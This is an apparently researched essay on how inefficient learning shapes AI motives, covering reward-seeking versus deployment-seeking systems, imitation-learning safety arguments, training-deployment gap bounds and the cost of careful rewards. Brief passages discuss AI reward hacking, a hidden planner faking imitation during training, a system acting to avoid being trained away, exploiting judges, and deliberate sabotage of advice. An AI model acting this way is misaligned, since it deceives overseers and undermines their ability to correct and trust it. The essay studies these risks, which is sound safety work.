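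All three systems have the lowest possible regret in training, so we can't tell them apart by their regret. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, emphasises that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes. Developers might distinguish some of these systems by making a credible offer of high reward for a harmful action. A system that pursues reward would accept, while one that aims to stay in use has a reason to refuse, because it would expect developers to train the behaviour away before deployment.

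Inefficient learning changes which motives are likely. A system with a distant goal earns full reward only if it understands its situation and plans well, so weak planning makes such goals less likely relative to simple habits. Early experience may also matter. An AI that is caught cheating a few times early in training may never try a subtler form of cheating that would earn more, just as an agent may never pull lever B again after a few disappointments. The essay acknowledges that its model predicts poorly when motives depend on such chance events.

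One commenter argued that the first dangerously capable AIs will probably be far from optimal, so their initial tendencies are more informative than the optimum. The essay's author partly agreed and called for more experiments. The mouse's behaviour at step 2,000 supports the commenter's point, since it reflected which policies were easy to learn more than which policy was best. The essay also leaves out what an AI might do after reflecting on its own motives, which the follow-up calls an important omission.

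### Imitators that fall short

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply a similar inference to systems trained to copy people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation, easy to distinguish from a person. They argue that the target of training is therefore safe, and that an advanced imitator should come close to it. A critic objected that the training data cannot show what people would do with total power, because nobody has ever had it.

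The argument is about "sufficiently advanced" imitators, and the paper does not treat weaker ones separately. It comes closest when it discusses the worry that a messy system might settle on the wrong explanation of its training data if two explanations differ only slightly, such as "pursue a goal as a person would" and "pursue the goal in the best possible way". Cohen and Hutter answer that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, regardless of how close they are to a better one, so an advanced algorithm will probably make a small change if it would improve the fit.

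A less advanced algorithm may fail to imitate humans in rare situations. The mouse network kept its corner-seeking policy despite millions of episodes of contrary evidence, and Li and Teng's altered predictor shows that an algorithm can have a very low average error and still make thousands of bad predictions in a rare environment. Opportunities to seize power are presumably rare in records of human behaviour. Such failures alone would not make a weak imitator dangerous, since taking over the world also requires great competence.

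One of their replies also depends on the length of training. Some researchers worry that an imitator could contain a hidden planner that imitates faithfully during training and pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner's only useful function during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates. A component that always approves would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both pictures and music, then gradually loses its knowledge of music when it trains only on pictures. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on the network's design. The argument is also weaker if training stops early.

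Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study imperfect imitators in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. A single mistake can lead an imitator into situations that the person it copies would never have reached. Their imitator asks the person for help when it is unsure, and they prove that events unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely while the imitator learns. Adding rewards makes the problem worse, because keeping a reward-driven agent close to a Bayesian imitator does not reliably prevent bad behaviour, as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

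Pure imitation may also limit what a system can learn. In an online discussion of the argument, one participant imagined training a network on the complete record of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster. The participant was sure that the network couldn't continue to superhuman play without further training, and saw the same obstacle to imitating scientists who spend years on a new field. A developer could add another learning method, but then the system would no longer be a pure imitator. For example, a Pac-Man program that had learned from players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it then trained for points. Another participant expected that better methods would imitate how people learn as well as what they do. No experiment has yet settled the question.

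### The gap between training and deployment

A system may act almost ideally in training but much less so in deployment. Qian and colleagues measure irrationality by adding up the value lost through each suboptimal action. Their "rational risk gap" is the difference between the expected total loss over a run in deployment and the average total loss over the training episodes.

The gap between a learning agent and an ideal rational agent has an extrinsic and an intrinsic component. The extrinsic component arises when the deployment environment differs from the training environment. The intrinsic component arises because the agent learns from a limited number of episodes, generated by its own policy as that policy changes.

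For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Qian and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

| Source of the gap | Term in the bound |
|---|---|
| Different starting states | 2LH × W₀ |
| Different rules | 2LH²(M + 1) × W |
| Changes in the policy during training | 2PH√(2 ln A) |
| Flexibility of the value estimates | 4 × the sum of their Rademacher complexities |
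| Limited number of episodes, T | 6H²√(ln(4H/δ)/(2T)) |

W₀ and W are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Rademacher complexity measures how well the possible value functions can fit random plus and minus signs attached to the states the agent has visited. A is the number of actions, and L, M and P are constants that limit how strongly values and states respond to changes.

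More training reduces the last term and usually the Rademacher term, but not the first three. Because the second term contains H², a small difference in the rules can matter a lot over a long run. The third term remains even if training and deployment are identical. With 10 steps, four actions and P = 1, it is about 33 points, while the gap can never exceed 55. The sum of the terms is only an upper limit on the gap, so the true gap may shrink to zero. The proof also requires the policy to change extremely slowly. With four actions and 1,000 episodes, the KL divergence between one episode's policy and the next can be at most about 0.000006 nats.

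A small gap means that behaviour in training is a good guide to behaviour in deployment. The agent may still be irrational, because an agent that loses 20 points in both has a gap of zero.

Qian and colleagues tested their theory with DQN on two small standard tasks, driving a taxi to deliver a passenger and crossing a grid beside a cliff. The environment replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training but not in deployment. As the theory predicts, the gap grew with the share of replaced actions, which ranged from 0 to 70%.

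The theory also suggests that discouraging large network weights should reduce the gap by making the value estimates less flexible. The results on this point are less clear, although the paper describes them as fully agreeing with its hypotheses.

| Strength of the penalty on large weights | Gap, taxi | Gap, cliff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 ± 22.9 | 206.7 ± 26.5 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.1 ± 5.7 | 150.1 ± 18.1 |
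| 10⁻⁴ | 17.2 ± 5.7 | 204.5 ± 24.5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 27.0 ± 25.0 | 167.8 ± 12.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.3 ± 6.8 | 206.7 ± 46.3 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.2 ± 5.6 | 162.7 ± 16.8 |

The strongest penalty worked best in both tasks. But two of the five settings made almost no difference in the cliff task, and the weakest penalty did nearly as well as the strongest in the taxi task. Each figure is an average of only five runs, so chance may explain much of this pattern.

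### Training once and using the result many times

An inefficient learner can still be very useful if its owner has to train it only once. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would reach retirement age early in the training and, even once trained, could work on only one project at a time. A model can do the same reading quickly on many machines, and any number of copies can then use what it learned.

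Suppose it costs $100 million to teach a model a skill. If a billion sessions use the skill, the cost is 10 cents per session. If only 10,000 do, it is $10,000 per session, and hiring a person is probably cheaper. Inefficient training therefore matters mainly for rare tasks.

If Patel is right, a company's competitors can also obtain much of an expensive skill without paying the full cost of teaching it. He cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that open models were only four months behind the best closed ones. He says this is because developers can easily collect training data from a public model's answers, whereas the details of how a company trains its models are harder to copy.

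The shortfall is clearer on new tasks. Patel writes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not enabled AI to do complex, open-ended work with robots. He expects the effect on office jobs to vary. Much of the work of bank tellers and travel agents was predictable enough to automate before modern AI, while software engineers deal every day with problems unlike those in any training set. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

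Patel may overstate the problem, for two reasons. A model may learn a new task in context, without new training, as GPT-6 and its successor did with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. And tasks that are individually rare may belong to a common family, which is what matters in Li and Teng's bound on average error. Robotics still supports Patel's view, because a few examples in the input have not been enough there.

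AI companies hope to avoid the problem by automating AI research and then using the automated researchers to make learning more efficient. Patel leaves open whether systems that learn inefficiently can do this.

### How much care each reward receives

Inefficient training may also affect the quality of what a system learns. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argued that if training needs fewer rewards, developers can put more effort into getting each one right. For example, a company with a million hours of expert time can spend an hour on each of a million rewards, but only 3.6 seconds on each of a billion.

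As an example of careful rewards, the commenter imagined copying the entire staff of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for every reward and giving the copies a week to study what the AI did before scoring it. Real developers could do something like this for a small number of rewards at most.

Reinforcement learning needs many rewards partly because each one contains little information. If an AI succeeds at a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail result provides at most this many bits:

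−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Each result provides at most one bit of information, when success and failure are equally likely. If the AI succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each result provides about 0.011 bits on average, so a thousand attempts provide about 11 bits.

Careless rewards do lasting harm if they consistently favour the wrong behaviour. According to the essay, when cheating earns more reward than following instructions, the motives that developers intended no longer earn the most reward. Training then favours other motives, and more training of the same kind increases the pressure towards them.

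The number of rewards can be a misleading measure of how much care can go into them. A programmer can write one good automatic test and use it to score a million attempts, so the care behind those scores depends on the work that went into the test. But a flaw in the test affects all million scores.

Better methods can also reduce the number of human judgements needed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. The paper's method tracks the uncertainty in the second model's predictions and uses it to select which answers people compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the results of a standard method that used 200,000.

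Another approach is to use a cheap judge for most of the scoring and experts only to check the judge. In one set of experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, fully recovered its usual performance with a tenth of the expert samples when it learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers. Reinforcement learning against the cheap judge recovered at most about 35% of the performance with a thirtieth of the samples, most of which were used to choose between judges and to check whether the model had begun to exploit the judges.

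Greater efficiency also has drawbacks. If a system learns as much from one judgement as it once did from ten, a mistaken judgement can do more damage. Some safety researchers also worry that making human feedback more efficient could bring very powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Others expect commercial pressure to make training more efficient whatever safety researchers do.

Efficient learning also doesn't help when supervisors can't tell good work from bad. The commenter imagined an AI that learned as efficiently as a human child, a virtual copy of the mathematician John von Neumann at age five. A company could afford a hundred teachers for him and might raise him well for a while. But if he later advised on something like the Manhattan Project, his teachers might not be able to tell whether he had deliberately put a subtle error in his advice.
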